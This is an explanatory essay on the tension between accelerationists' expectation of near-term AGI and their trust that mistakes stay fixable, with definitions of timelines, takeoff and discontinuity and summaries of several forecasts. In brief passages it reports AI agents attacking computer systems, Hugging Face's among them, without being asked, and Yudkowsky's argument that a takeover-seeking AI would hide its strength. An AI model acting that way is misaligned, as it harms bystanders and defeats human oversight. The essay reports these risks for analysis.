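# Expecting AGI soon while denying a fast takeoff: a tension in AI accelerationism

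## What is the apparent contradiction in the accelerationist position?

AI accelerationism is the view that AI development should speed up, or at least that governments should not slow it down. Accelerationists include pseudonymous social media posters, venture capitalists and advisers to the US president. Their main opponents, safety advocates, think that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe and that its development needs precautions or limits.

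Many accelerationists believe that AI will soon transform everything, including medicine, science, and most kinds of work. Many also assume that nothing will happen too fast to fix. If an AI system does damage, they expect people to notice, firms to change their products, and customers and courts to punish the careless. The expected transformation is their reason to hurry, and the assumption that mistakes will stay fixable makes hurrying look safe. The two beliefs appear to conflict, because a change near enough and large enough to justify the rush seems likely to happen too fast for people to correct its mistakes.

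A policy dispute from 2026 shows the difficulty on a small scale. In May, Mythos, a highly capable model from the AI company Anthropic, rattled the White House enough that officials considered reviewing the most advanced models before release. According to Basu (2026), in *The All-In-ification of Trump's AI agenda*, President Trump then watered down a plan for a 90-day review, after his adviser David Sacks and industry leaders warned that three months was an eternity in frontier AI. That is a strong claim about speed. It is an awkward one for anybody who would skip the review on the ground that people can repair mistakes afterwards, because three months is very little time for a court or a legislature to repair anything. (Sacks need not have relied on that ground. He and the others also argued that a delay would slow American companies while China raced ahead, and one can want to win a race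 without any opinion about how easily mistakes get fixed.)

### The accelerationists

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, gave this outlook a theory. A Twitter user under the name Beff Jezos announced the movement in May 2022. The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* records a mixed reception, with several users asking what e/acc was. Studio Dirt reports that the movement's main texts appeared on the newsletter platform Substack from July 2022, and that e/acc describes itself as leaderless. But Upstream's podcast episode *Beff Jezos on doxxing, e/acc, and why crypto will save AI* (2023) lists another pseudonymous user, bayeslord, as Jezos's co-founder. In December 2023 Forbes revealed that Jezos was Guillaume Verdon, a former quantum computing engineer at Google who had since co-founded Extropic, a startup with about $14 million in early funding to develop a new kind of chip for AI. Reason's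 *Guillaume Verdon* describes his aim as making sure that human-level AI arrives quickly and stays beyond the control of any single company or government.

In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, Beff starts from the physicist Jeremy England's work on how matter can rearrange itself to capture more of the energy flowing through it. Beff treats life as one result of this process, intelligence as a faster version of it, and capitalism as a version that works through firms and markets. He argues that when a new technology appears, societies should let the whole system adapt by itself. In his view, regulators see only part of a chaotic system and use crude models of it, and an error at the top of a hierarchy spreads downwards. Competition does better because it tries many things at once. He borrows a theorem from the biologist Ronald Fisher, according to which a population's average fitness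 changes at a rate proportional to the variance in fitness among its members. Beff expects heavy regulation to reduce variety, which would then slow adaptation.

The universe's tendency towards something does not show that anyone should want it. A reader made this objection under the post, with the example of a doctor who leaves a cancer patient untreated because the ecosystem could use her nutrients. One can still take seriously the claim that competition corrects mistakes better than central control, which has a longer history and does not depend on thermodynamics. But competition needs time to correct mistakes. Fisher's theorem is about the rate of adaptation, which can be too low. Beff wants people to trust adaptation and also to hasten its limit, the "technocapital singularity", so both halves of the tension are present in a founding text of e/acc. The notes give no date for that limit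 and no estimate of how long it would take to reach.

Venture capitalists soon took up similar views, mostly without the physics. Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the web browser company Netscape and the investment firm a16z, published a 5,000-word "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" in October 2023. He argued on moral grounds that slowing AI causes deaths that AI would have prevented. Meyer (2023), in *Marc Andreessen's 'Techno-Optimist Manifesto' is both political and utopian, despite his denials*, read the manifesto as a defence of endless growth and libertarian capitalism, and complained that it treated even risk management as an enemy. Justen, in *A guide to the AI tribes*, finds that fewer people now identify as e/acc than at the movement's peak in 2024, and that its outlook passed to what he calls the Tech Right, a group of investors and executives allied with Trump.

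Sacks is the clearest link between that group and the government. He is an investor and co-host of the podcast "All-In", and he spent the first year of Trump's second term as the president's AI czar. He has since left the White House, but Basu reports that he co-chairs the president's science council, where Andreessen also has a seat. In September 2026 Trump called in to a live event of the podcast and dismissed fears of an AI catastrophe as a "hoax". But his government has not been purely accelerationist. Later that month, Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). His party does not always follow the Tech Right either. When Sacks and his allies tried in July 2025 to penalise states that regulate AI, the proposal lost by 99 votes to 1.

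### The safety advocates

The other camp, which works on AI safety, partly shares the accelerationists' origins. Justen, who discloses that his employer receives money from a major funder of AI safety work, traces it to the Extropians, an optimistic mailing list of the 1990s whose members looked forward to a technological "singularity". One member was the teenage Eliezer Yudkowsky, who around 1998 wanted to reach the singularity as fast as possible and so was in effect an accelerationist. By 2001 he was working on how to design a benevolent AI. He never found a solution that satisfied him, and he now wants AI development to stop. The community around his writings, LessWrong, became one centre of safety work. Another formed around effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good, and its largest funder, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), which has directed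 more than $530 million to AI safety since 2016.

After the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, the camp became much broader. The AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio joined it, and the heads of several leading AI companies endorsed a public statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Its members want different things. Nate Soares, co-author of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, thinks time is running out to stop a superhuman AI from wiping out humanity. Kaste (2025), reporting for NPR, notes the fear among safety researchers that such an AI would act quickly. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, builds the technology but wants to build it more slowly. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls a halt infeasible and undesirable, and proposes legal speed limits on the use of AI to build better AI. Some safety advocates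 see his company as a cautious builder that may prevent disaster, while others see it as hypocritical. E/acc supporters call everyone who would slow AI down for safety's sake "decels" (Fortune, 2023).

### The terms of the argument

AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do about everything a skilled person can do by thinking. For example, the same system could do a company's accounts and draft its contracts, both well. People set the threshold for AGI at different levels, so two forecasters who name the same year may be predicting different things.

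Superintelligence is AI far better than the best humans at nearly all thinking tasks. Chess programs are already far better than chess champions at chess, and a superintelligence would also be far better than scientists and generals at their work. The word recently gained a second meaning in the United States. Compton (2026), in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*, reports that it became the federal government's preferred term for AI in September 2026, and The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presents it as a replacement for "artificial intelligence". This new meaning is so broad that it could include a spam filter, but arguments about the speed of AI progress use the older, narrower one.

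Recursive self-improvement is AI doing the research that produces better AI, which then does that research better. Similarly, a workshop can use its lathe to cut parts for a more precise lathe, then use that one to make the next. In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that recursive self-improvement was starting to happen across the industry and was the main reason AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer.

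The remaining terms, timeline and takeoff, are about timing. The timeline is how long it will be until AGI arrives. Takeoff is the passage from AGI to superintelligence, or to a world transformed by AI. If AGI were a railway, the timeline would be how long a town waits for its first train, and takeoff would be the period from the train's arrival until the town has rearranged its trade and working day around the railway. A fast takeoff lasts months or less, and a slow one lasts years or longer. Even a slow takeoff may be quick by historical standards, since railways took decades to transform the places they reached.

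A discontinuity is a jump in capability far above the earlier trend. Suppose stagecoaches had been gaining one mile an hour every decade, and the first train ran three times as fast as the best coach. The train would be a discontinuity even if the line took twenty years to build and people took another twenty to get used to it.

### Why speed matters

Societies have handled most dangerous technologies by trial and error. Early steam boilers exploded, engineers studied the wreckage, and in time inspectors and insurers insisted on better ones. This works only if people survive the early errors and learn from them before something much more powerful comes into use. Slow change helps a lot with learning in time and somewhat with survival, since early failures then tend to involve weaker systems. If AI changes slowly, people can handle most of its dangers by trial and error too, and the main effect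 of heavy precautions taken in advance is delay. Both camps see that delay as a real harm. Amodei mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

If change is fast, precautions have to come first, because by the time anyone has understood a failure and agreed on a remedy, the system that failed is obsolete and its successors are in use everywhere. The order therefore depends on how the pace of AI compares with the correction time, which is the time from the start of a problem until a working remedy is in place. Correction can be very slow where it depends on governments. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei (2026) likens lawmakers to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello to another tree. He argues that in the several years Congress can take to act, AI can go from an amusing toy to "a country of geniuses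 in a datacenter". He grants that legislatures often have good reasons to be slow. Accelerationists can reply that they would leave correction to markets because firms and customers react much sooner than Congress does.

The same event can look reassuring or alarming depending on how fast one expects AI to progress. In the summer of 2026, a swarm of AI agents from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, attacked computer systems without being asked to, including those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. For someone who expects slow progress, this is close to the ideal case for trial and error, because the fault came to light before it did much harm. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a comparable swarm could be capable of taking over the entire internet, at a possible cost of hundreds of billions of dollars. If he is roughly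 right, the industry has less than a year to fix the fault, and the extra year or two that he hopes to gain by slowing down would be very valuable.

How well a takeoff goes depends on more than its speed. A mistake that nobody can undo is as final in a slow takeoff as in a fast one, and a fast takeoff might go well if the AI systems reliably did what people wanted.

### Two cautions

The apparent contradiction concerns accelerationists who expect AGI soon and also count on people, markets and firms to keep up. Not all accelerationists hold both views. McQue (2026), in *The AI safety debate is confusing*, describes the wider dispute as one among many competing voices rather than two sides, and Justen warns that knowing someone's group does not tell you their exact beliefs. Some people want AI to go faster because they expect it to be a useful, fairly ordinary technology that improves over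 decades. They face no contradiction because they do not expect AGI soon. Others might expect a very fast takeoff and welcome it. Beff declares no particular allegiance to biological life, and someone who is content for machines to succeed humans does not need humans to have time to fix things.

Even for them, the tension is not necessarily a contradiction. Two statements contradict each other when they cannot both be true, and they are in tension when the reasons for believing one are also reasons for doubting the other. Suppose a homeowner says that her house will sell within a week and that nobody will pay more than the asking price. Both may be true. But if she expects a quick sale because forty people want the house, she needs to explain why they will not bid against each other. She may have an explanation (perhaps none of the forty can borrow any more), and accelerationists may have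 one too.

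## How do short timelines, fast takeoff and discontinuous progress differ?

Someone who says AI is moving fast may mean a short timeline, a fast takeoff or discontinuous progress, and can expect any one of these without the others. So when an accelerationist denies a "fast takeoff", it matters which claim they are denying.

### Four invented futures

Suppose that researchers could score AI capability on a single scale, and that superintelligence meant a score about 4,000 times as high as that of the first AGI. (No such scale exists, and the number only serves to make the arithmetic easy.)

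In the *one-year climb*, AGI arrives in January 2028 and superintelligence in January 2029. Capability never jumps suddenly, but the time it takes to double shrinks gradually over years and is down to one month by 2028.

In the *twenty-year climb*, AGI also arrives in January 2028, but capability doubles only every twenty months, about the same rate as before AGI. Superintelligence arrives in 2048.

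In the *late explosion* scenario, AGI arrives in 2045 and superintelligence follows within a week, during which capability doubles every fourteen hours.

In the *plateau* scenario, researchers discover a new method in 2028, and a single training run takes AI from far below human level to AGI. Progress then stalls, and decades later there is still nothing more capable than AGI.

| Future | AGI arrives | From AGI to superintelligence | Sudden jump? |
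|---|---|---|---|
| One-year climb | 2028 | 1 year | No |
| Twenty-year climb | 2028 | 20 years | No |
| Late explosion | 2045 | 1 week | Depends on the definition |
| Plateau | 2028 | Decades, if ever | Yes, on the way to AGI |

(A takeoff of exactly one year sits on the border between fast and slow. Anyone who minds can make it eleven months.)

Three of these futures share an AGI date, so the date alone is almost no guide to how much time people would have afterwards. For example, White House officials considered a 90-day review in May 2026. In the one-year climb, AI would be about eight times as capable at the end of such a review as at the start. In the twenty-year climb, it would be about 11% more capable, and most of the reviewers' findings would still apply.

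2028 is an early date for AGI, but not an eccentric one. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the group's forecasters, moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An AI company with an automated coder would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for their work. AGI would come later. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Kokotajlo's colleague Eli Lifland said Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2030, with 2028 or 2029 the most likely date.

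The late explosion combines a long timeline with an extremely fast takeoff. In 2026, someone who expected this scenario could truthfully say that AGI was nearly two decades away and still have reason to worry. It is less clear whether the scenario contains a discontinuity. If capability had been doubling once a year before 2045, the week would bring twelve years of progress, far above the earlier trend. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* also compares a jump with the earlier trend, but it treats rapid self-improvement separately. Under that approach, an AI that improved itself in twelve quick steps would not count as a discontinuity, but one whose gains all came from a single new idea would.

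The plateau is a clearer case of discontinuity without a takeoff to superintelligence. A jump can carry AI up to human level, from human level to something much higher, or both. In the plateau, it only carries AI up to human level.

Subtracting one published forecast date from another does not give the expected length of a takeoff. Lifland's median for the automated coder was 2032 and his median for AGI was 2035, three years later, yet his median for the time between the two was only about 1.25 years. These figures are consistent because each step will probably be short but could take a very long time, and a long delay in either step makes AGI late. The median for the total time is therefore longer than the sum of the medians for the two steps.

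All four futures are conceivable, but they need not be equally likely. In the simulations behind AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), takeoff tends to be faster when AGI arrives early, though Kokotajlo is unsure whether that is right.

### Smooth growth can be very fast

Progress can be fast without being discontinuous. A quantity that doubles every month grows 4,096-fold in a year, because twelve doublings multiply it by 2<sup>12</sup>. But it grows by only about 2.3% a day, so someone who checked it every morning would never see a jump.

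Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, compares continuous but fast progress to Mount Everest, where each point is only slightly higher or lower than the points a millimetre away, but the slopes are still steep. He was writing about a forecast by Tom Davidson, a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy, and admitted that he had been wrong to call forecasts of that kind "slow".

In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (2023), Davidson forecasts how long it will take to get from AI that could do a fifth of all cognitive work to AI that could do all of it. Even if the pace of progress never changes suddenly, he gives about a 15% chance that this takes less than a year and a 60% chance that it takes less than five.

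How long takeoff lasts depends mostly on two quantities. One is how much more "effective compute" the better AI needs, meaning computing power adjusted for improvements in algorithms. Davidson's best guess is 10,000 times as much. The other is how quickly the effective compute in the largest training runs will grow then. He thinks it will probably grow more than fivefold a year, partly because AI will be helping with the research, and that it could grow a hundredfold. A gap of 10,000 takes nearly six years to close at fivefold a year and two years at a hundredfold, with continuous progress in both cases.

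People can also mistake smooth growth for a jump. In Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Alexander imagines an AI whose effective IQ starts at 0.1 and triples every year. The year it goes from 5 to 15, somebody publishes a paper about it in an obscure journal, and the year it goes from 66 to 200, all of society changes. The growth rate is the same in both years, but most people would say AI had suddenly arrived. A smooth curve of test scores is therefore weak evidence that AI's effects on the world will also be smooth.

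### Three ways to time a takeoff

In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined takeoff as the transition from human-level AI to superintelligence. He distinguished it from the wait for human-level AI, and noted that one could expect a long wait followed by a very fast takeoff. He defined a slow takeoff as one lasting decades or centuries, a moderate one as months or years, and a fast one as minutes, hours or days. He thought a slow takeoff was unlikely. Most people now use a much more compressed scale, so many would call a three-year takeoff slow, though it is moderate by Bostrom's definition.

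This definition is simple, but its start and end points are hard to identify. AI may be far better than people at some tasks while still worse at others, in which case there is no obvious day on which it reaches human level. For the end point, Bostrom had in mind an intelligence vastly greater than that of all humanity combined. Lifland uses a lower bar, requiring a superintelligence to lead the best human by twice as much as the best human leads the median one. Two people who both predict two years from AGI to superintelligence may therefore be measuring different intervals. Bostrom's definition also leaves out AI's effects on the world before it reaches human level.

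In 2018, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed calling a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some four-year interval before it first doubles over a single year. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, and doubling in one takes 100%. World output currently doubles about every 25 years, which is growth of about 3% a year, so even in a "slow" takeoff the economy would at some point grow more than six times as fast as it does today.

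A worked example from the discussion of *a slow takeoff might still look fast* shows how quick the slow path can be. Say that people produce 100 units a year, that AI can do the same work as people, and that AI output triples every year. When AI output reaches 100 the total is 200, and a year later it is 400, which is the first doubling within a year. Count back four years from the 200 and AI was producing barely 1 unit. Total output in successive years runs as follows:

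101, 104, 111, 133, 200, 400

The rise from 101 to 200 is slightly less than a doubling, but ordinary growth in what people produce would make up the difference. This takeoff therefore counts as slow, even though annual growth goes from about 2% to 100% within five years. If AI output quadrupled every year instead, the takeoff would count as fast.

Economic output has the advantage that statisticians already measure it, but it can miss most of what matters about a takeoff. Astral Codex Ten sets out two practical objections from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects a fast takeoff. Regulators may keep useful AI off the market for years, so that capability grows and output does not. And an AI that wanted to overthrow people would have a motive to appear weaker than it was until it could succeed. In 2021 Yudkowsky wrote that he mainly expected growth to stay around 5% a year until everybody suddenly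 died, in which case output would not have shown the takeoff.

Whether a takeoff counts as slow under Christiano's test also depends partly on timelines. Suppose that world output first doubles within a year in 2030. For the takeoff to count as slow, output must already have doubled over the four years from the start of 2026 to the end of 2029. If output grows by about 3% in 2026, it would have to grow by about 25% in each of the next three years. The sooner somebody expects explosive growth, the harder it is for them to expect a slow takeoff in this sense, because less time is left for the four-year doubling.

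Davidson's measure is about what AI is able to do. His clock starts when AI could readily perform 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value, and stops when it could perform 100%. Assuming that AGI arrives by 2100, he gave these rough odds:

| Time from 20% to 100% | Probability |
|---|---|
| Under 3 months | 10% |
| Under 1 year | 25% |
| Under 3 years | 50% |
| Under 10 years | 80% |

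Davidson warned that the numbers were "not robust", and they vary widely with the assumptions. Counting only AI research tasks lowers the chance of a takeoff in under three years to 30%, because he expects AI to automate that work earlier than the rest of the economy. If AGI needs 100,000 times less computing power than he assumed, the chance rises to 70%. Developments since 2023 favour a faster takeoff. AI Futures Project reports that Davidson's model originally put AGI in 2040, but computing power and algorithms have improved faster than he expected. With the newer data, the model's median date for AGI is in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

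The measure's starting point may not mean much. Davidson points out that people may have automated more than 80% of the cognitive tasks of 1700, when most workers farmed, by methods that came nowhere near automating the rest. AI might likewise reach 20% through simple tricks and then take decades over the remainder. The measure also leaves out whether anyone uses the AI. Davidson treats that separately, as "impact takeoff", and guesses it would take about ten years to go from using AI in 20% of economic tasks to using it in more than 95%. This assumes that the AI does what people want. If it does not, he expects its impact to grow faster than its capability did, because the AI could ignore anyone holding it back.

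Davidson measures takeoff up to AGI, which is roughly where Bostrom starts measuring. Davidson expects superintelligence less than a year after AGI unless people choose to go slower. His "three-year takeoff" is therefore a takeoff of under a year by something like Bostrom's measure, and an accelerationist who cited it as evidence of a gradual transition would be leaving out the fastest part.

The plateau shows how badly the measures can disagree. By Davidson's, its takeoff is nearly instantaneous, since AI goes from below 20% to 100% in one training run. By Bostrom's, it is extremely slow and may never finish. By Christiano's, it could be either, depending on how quickly firms put AGI to work. (Ajeya Cotra, another forecaster, would look instead at the physical technology that AI makes possible.)

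Some newer forecasts measure the time from the automated coder to superintelligence, so they cover the end of Davidson's period and all of the time after AGI. In December 2025 Lifland, who is known for a scenario of explosive progress, gave this stretch a 30% chance of taking less than a year and a 60% chance of taking less than three. In the AXRP interview, speaking from memory, he put his median at two years but still gave about a one-in-five chance to a slow takeoff lasting ten years or more.

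### The dispute over "slow takeoff"

Christiano called his own expectation a slow takeoff, but he also argued that a slower takeoff means faster progress. This makes sense if both kinds of takeoff reach superintelligence on the same date, say 2040. In a fast takeoff, the world of 2038 looks fairly normal, because AI that falls short of AGI has not been useful enough to change it. In a slow takeoff, this weaker AI is already making the economy grow by 20% or 30% a year in 2038. AI has larger effects in the slow case at every point before superintelligence. Astral Codex Ten draws the two paths on the same graph, and the "slow" line is higher throughout.

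Christiano expected this because he thought a worse version of something is usually easier to build than a good one, and a slightly worse AGI would be worth almost as much as a real AGI. Somebody should therefore build the slightly worse one first, and it should have large effects before the real AGI arrives. By then, he thought, governments and the public would already know that something enormous was happening. He still gave a fast takeoff about a one in three chance.

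Yudkowsky thought it disingenuous to describe a slow takeoff as faster progress. He said people who expect a slow takeoff usually also expect AI's large effects to come later, measured from today. The two sides can't assume the same date for superintelligence, because that date depends on what they disagree about. On the graph he considered correct, the slow-takeoff line starts to rise a little before the fast-takeoff line peaks, climbs gently, and peaks later.

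Christiano's comparison does depend on where one fixes the date, but his claim about order does not. He claims that AI will change the world a great deal before superintelligence exists. Yudkowsky rejects this too, because he thinks something with 95% of the necessary technology may have almost none of the effect. For example, chimpanzees have brains quite similar to ours, but they have not got a tenth of the way to the Moon. Christiano replied that evolution did not select chimpanzees for skill with technology, whereas AI companies will work hard to make every version of their product useful. Alexander had some sympathy for both positions but came to think that the comparison with chimpanzees should not carry much weight.

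The phrase "slow takeoff" also caused confusion. Raemon (2024), in *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"*, recalls having long misunderstood it as a claim about calendar time, similar to what people now call long timelines. The confusion was natural because Christiano happened to expect both a smooth takeoff and a fairly long wait. But a smooth takeoff could well take less calendar time than a sudden one. If AI improves steadily, developers can use each version to help build the next, whereas a sudden jump tends to mean that AI contributed little to its own development until near the end.

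Raemon wanted people to say "smooth" and "sharp", or "soft" and "hard", instead of "slow" and "fast", and feared that policymakers who heard "slow" would plan for decades they did not have. Raemon offered to bet on this but gave no example of a policymaker making the mistake. There is better evidence that the term misled people closer to the field. One reader of Raemon's post had seen slow takeoff as a reason for optimism, thinking there would be time to fix things as AI gradually grew more powerful. The same reader took "fast" to refer to the steepness of the curve, and suggested describing forecasts as rapid or gradual and, separately, as soon or late.

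Many accelerationists rely on the hope of fixing things along the way, and Christiano's kind of slow takeoff gives that hope only modest support. He expected people to have some time to experiment with safety methods and policymakers to have some time to respond. But he also expected the whole process to take only a few years, and warned that people could easily fail to cope unless they prepared in advance.

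## What have accelerationists said about how soon and how fast AI will change things?

Davidson and Lifland attach probabilities to their forecasts, but the best-known accelerationist texts contain almost none. Their authors promise enormous change and trust society to adapt, but rarely say when the change will come or how long it will take. Some accelerationists became more specific about speed in 2026. Two of them, OpenAI head Sam Altman and investor Ben Horowitz, did so to express worry about how fast the change would be.

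### Large promises without dates

In his notes of July 2022, Beff favours markets over top-down control, which he writes is counterproductive "on sufficiently long timescales". An adaptive system needs time to overtake a static one, and he doesn't say how much. This matters a great deal because he also wants to hasten the "technocapital singularity". Competition corrects nothing until a firm with a safer product finds customers and its careless rivals lose them. If that takes five years and the passage to the singularity takes two, his argument does not cover the period that safety advocates worry about.

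His comparisons with evolution have the same problem. He points out that if every ancestral species had been scared of "evolutionary forks", humans would never have existed. Evolution does correct mistakes, but it takes many generations and usually works by killing the individuals that carry them. He also tells readers not to worry about "zombie" AI, meaning intelligence without consciousness, because he says conscious kinds will outcompete it. Even if he is right, he gives no reason to think zombie AI would be harmless in the meantime.

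In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, Andreessen (2023) writes, "We believe we are poised for an intelligence takeoff," one that will expand human capabilities to unimagined heights. He means something broader than superintelligence, an upward spiral of intelligence with three sources: markets recruit more of the world's clever people, people work more closely with machines, and AI makes both more capable. Someone could accept all of this and still doubt that AI will ever surpass the best human scientists.

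He is just as vague about the rate of change. He defines accelerationism as the deliberate propulsion of technology to fulfil what the futurist Ray Kurzweil calls the Law of Accelerating Returns, in which advances make further advances come faster. He wants to put intelligence and energy in a feedback loop and "drive them both to infinity". The nearest he comes to a target is wanting to raise everyone in the world to American levels of energy use and then multiply that by 1,000, but he sets no date for this. The thousandfold increase would take about 234 years if energy use grew by 3% a year, and ten years if it doubled every year. The manifesto is compatible with either rate, and it gives no date for AGI.

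Andreessen later writes that "change only happens on the margin", which is the line that sounds most like a denial of fast takeoff. Taken literally, it means that change comes in small steps from wherever things now stand. That rules out a discontinuity but not speed, since capability that doubles every month also grows in small daily steps. The line is also weak evidence of his views on AI, because he is explaining there why he is not a utopian and criticizing people who want to rebuild society from a plan. He immediately adds that many marginal changes can have big results.

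Andreessen's reasons for expecting society to cope are mostly economic. One is market discipline, which means that a seller whose buyers stay away either learns and changes or goes out of business. Another is comparative advantage, the principle that even someone who is best at everything gains by buying most things from others. He thinks this guarantees high employment "regardless of the level of technology".

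Comparative advantage implies that people will still have some useful work to do, but not that the work will pay well. Suppose that in an hour an AI can draft 100 contracts or teach 20 lessons, while a person can draft one contract or teach one lesson. In the time it takes to teach a lesson, the AI could draft five contracts, but the person could draft only one. More gets done if the AI drafts the contracts and the person teaches, even though the AI is better at both. But nobody will pay the teacher more for a lesson than the AI would cost, and the AI needs only three minutes to teach one. If anyone can rent as much AI as they like at $2 an hour, the teacher can earn at most ten cents a lesson.

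Andreessen expects prices to fall too, until physical goods are as cheap as pencils, so ten cents might buy quite a lot. He also cites 300 years in which technology raised wages. That history is good evidence about changes that took decades, during which workers could retire and their children could train for something else, but weaker evidence about a change that takes three years. He does not say whether he expects the change from AI to take decades or a few years.

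More than two years later, Andreessen still seemed to have mainly the slower kind of change in mind. According to a summary of The a16z Show's *Marc Andreessen on Why This Is the Most Important Moment* (2026), he expects "super empowered individuals" who can each do the work of a programmer, a designer and a product manager. He also thinks AI is arriving at a good time, because populations are starting to shrink and growth will depend on it. Both points assume that production will keep depending on people's numbers and skills for some time. Population decline is also slow. A country whose workforce shrinks by 1% a year loses about a tenth of it in a decade, and AI that could do all cognitive work would make up for that many times over.

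### Verdon on the singularity

On Lex Fridman's podcast in December 2023, soon after Forbes revealed that he was Beff Jezos, Verdon was more cautious about the singularity than his notes might suggest. He doubted that growth would reach a singularity in finite time and rejected the idea that AI's abilities would jump suddenly once it reached human level.

Verdon's first point is mathematical. A quantity that doubles every year is finite on every date. But if each doubling takes half as long as the one before (a year, then six months, then three), infinitely many doublings fit into two years, and the quantity reaches infinity on a definite date. This is called a finite-time singularity. Real processes run out of energy or materials first, so Verdon concedes very little by doubting that AI will follow such a curve to the end. In his second point, he denies that there will be a discontinuous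 jump. Neither point implies that people will have much time, because the one-year climb doesn't involve an infinity or a jump either.

Verdon relies mostly on the self-interest of firms and customers. He expected them to be cautious without being told to be, because people do not put money into things that harm them. This is reasonable when the buyer is harmed. A company whose AI accountant keeps losing invoices will soon cancel the contract. It works less well when the harm falls on a bystander. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, Hugging Face could not protect itself by declining to buy them. Lawsuits can make a careless firm pay for such damage, but they take far longer than cancelling a contract.

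Fridman suggested to Verdon that somebody in a basement could run an army of convincing bots and start a revolution. Verdon did not want to restrict what language models may say, and thought they would eventually have good ideas about how to run civilisation. He proposed labelling bots clearly and giving people a way to prove they are human while keeping their pseudonyms. This is a sensible remedy, and a fair example of how he thinks about risk. When a problem appears, he expects someone to invent a fix that leaves the technology unrestricted. He did not discuss how long millions of users would take to adopt such a system, or what the bots would do in the meantime.

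His case for haste did not depend on a date either. He said he did not think slowing down was "actually an option". He argued that people cooperate far more when the economy is growing, because in decline they have to fight over how to divide what is left. This argument supports growth in general and would have applied equally well in 1960 and 2023. Someone could accept it and still support delaying a particular technology by a year.

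Some of what he said was also not purely a forecast. Verdon believes that optimism and pessimism are "hyperstitious", meaning that a belief about the future makes that future more likely. He had seen pessimism about technology spreading online around the start of 2022, and he set out to build a movement of "viral optimism" against it. He might well be right about the effect. Founders who expect to fail do not start companies. But somebody who spreads confidence because confidence is useful has a reason to spread it whether or not the evidence supports it, so his assurances that the system "always adapts" are weaker evidence about how a takeoff would go. (Safety advocates face a version of the same suspicion, since a frightening forecast may be useful for getting governments to act.)

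### Two accelerationists who worry about speed

Altman is much more definite about how soon. In an episode of the a16z podcast released on 6 December 2026, he said that people in San Francisco were right that "we are on the eve of the singularity". Stanciuc (2026), in *Sam Altman says the singularity is near*, explains the singularity as the point where AI-driven change outruns people's ability to follow it, so saying that it is near implies that people will soon be unable to keep up. Beff's technocapital singularity is instead the limit of an economic process.

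Altman uses the word "singularity" loosely. The VC Corner's *Sam Altman Says We're Already Living Inside the Singularity* quotes him as saying on another podcast, "We are now, like, in the singularity." On a third, he called AGI very close and said that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 model was near the threshold, according to 龙's *Altman复盘OpenAI最艰难一年*, written for a Chinese financial news site. None of these remarks includes a year, but they all imply that the wait is short or over.

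In the a16z interview, which 凤凰网 published in an edited Chinese translation as *山姆奥特曼最新访谈* (2026), Altman says the future has become much harder to predict. He thinks people in 2000 could predict 2020 fairly well, and people in 2020 could roughly make out 2025, but he can't say anything confident about 2029. He expects the next models to invent things that were previously impossible to invent. These could be as small as a video game or as large as a space elevator. He is less sure about biology and medicine, where progress depends on physical experiments, and he does not know how much those will slow it down.

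Altman called himself a natural-born tech accelerationist, but then argued for limits. He said he was not highly confident that people would be all right if somebody started full recursive self-improvement. He therefore wants AI companies to agree on how fast and how far it may go. Stanciuc reports that he reached this conclusion with regret. A week before the podcast came out, he and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had proposed a limit on how much smarter than people AI may become. Altman reasons that people find it harder to control what they cannot understand.

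According to 凤凰网's translation, Altman thinks the limit could rise as people become more capable through better explanations from AI, discoveries in biology or devices that connect to the brain. OpenAI has suggested expressing the limit partly as perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text. Companies would agree not to push perplexity below a certain level, and would also take safety tests into account. OpenAI was still discussing the details with other companies, and Altman was fairly optimistic that they would agree.

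If an accelerationist is someone who opposes slowing AI by policy, then Altman is no longer one where self-improving AI is concerned. He still believes that AGI is near, but he no longer assumes that everything afterwards will be fixable. Accelerationists can reply with an argument Verdon made in 2023, that established AI companies might use safety proposals for regulatory capture, which means getting rules that suit them and burden their competitors. A shared limit could help a company that is already near the front, but it would also bind OpenAI, and Altman could be right about the danger whatever his motive.

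Horowitz is perhaps the more surprising of the two, because he founded a16z with Andreessen, who has compared slowing AI to murder. In 凤凰网's *奥特曼：我们正处在奇点前夜，下一代AI将发明过去无法发明的东西* (2026), another edited translation, the hosts of the firm's podcast say that they too are natural accelerationists. They say every technology since fire has had a good side and a bad side, but people used to have time to reduce the bad and make the most of the good, and they think people no longer do. Horowitz told Altman that he was somewhat worried about the speed. This is very close to how safety advocates describe the problem.

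Horowitz's example was encryption, which protects bank transfers and private messages. Much of it relies on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly but nobody has proved unsolvable, so in effect the security depends on the limits of human intelligence. 凤凰网 reports that in late November and early December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI told the US government that unreleased models had found mathematical weaknesses in existing systems. The weaknesses were not an immediate threat to everything, but the National Security Agency called for organisations to speed up their move to new encryption at once, and eight technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, brought forward their own deadlines to the first half of 2027.

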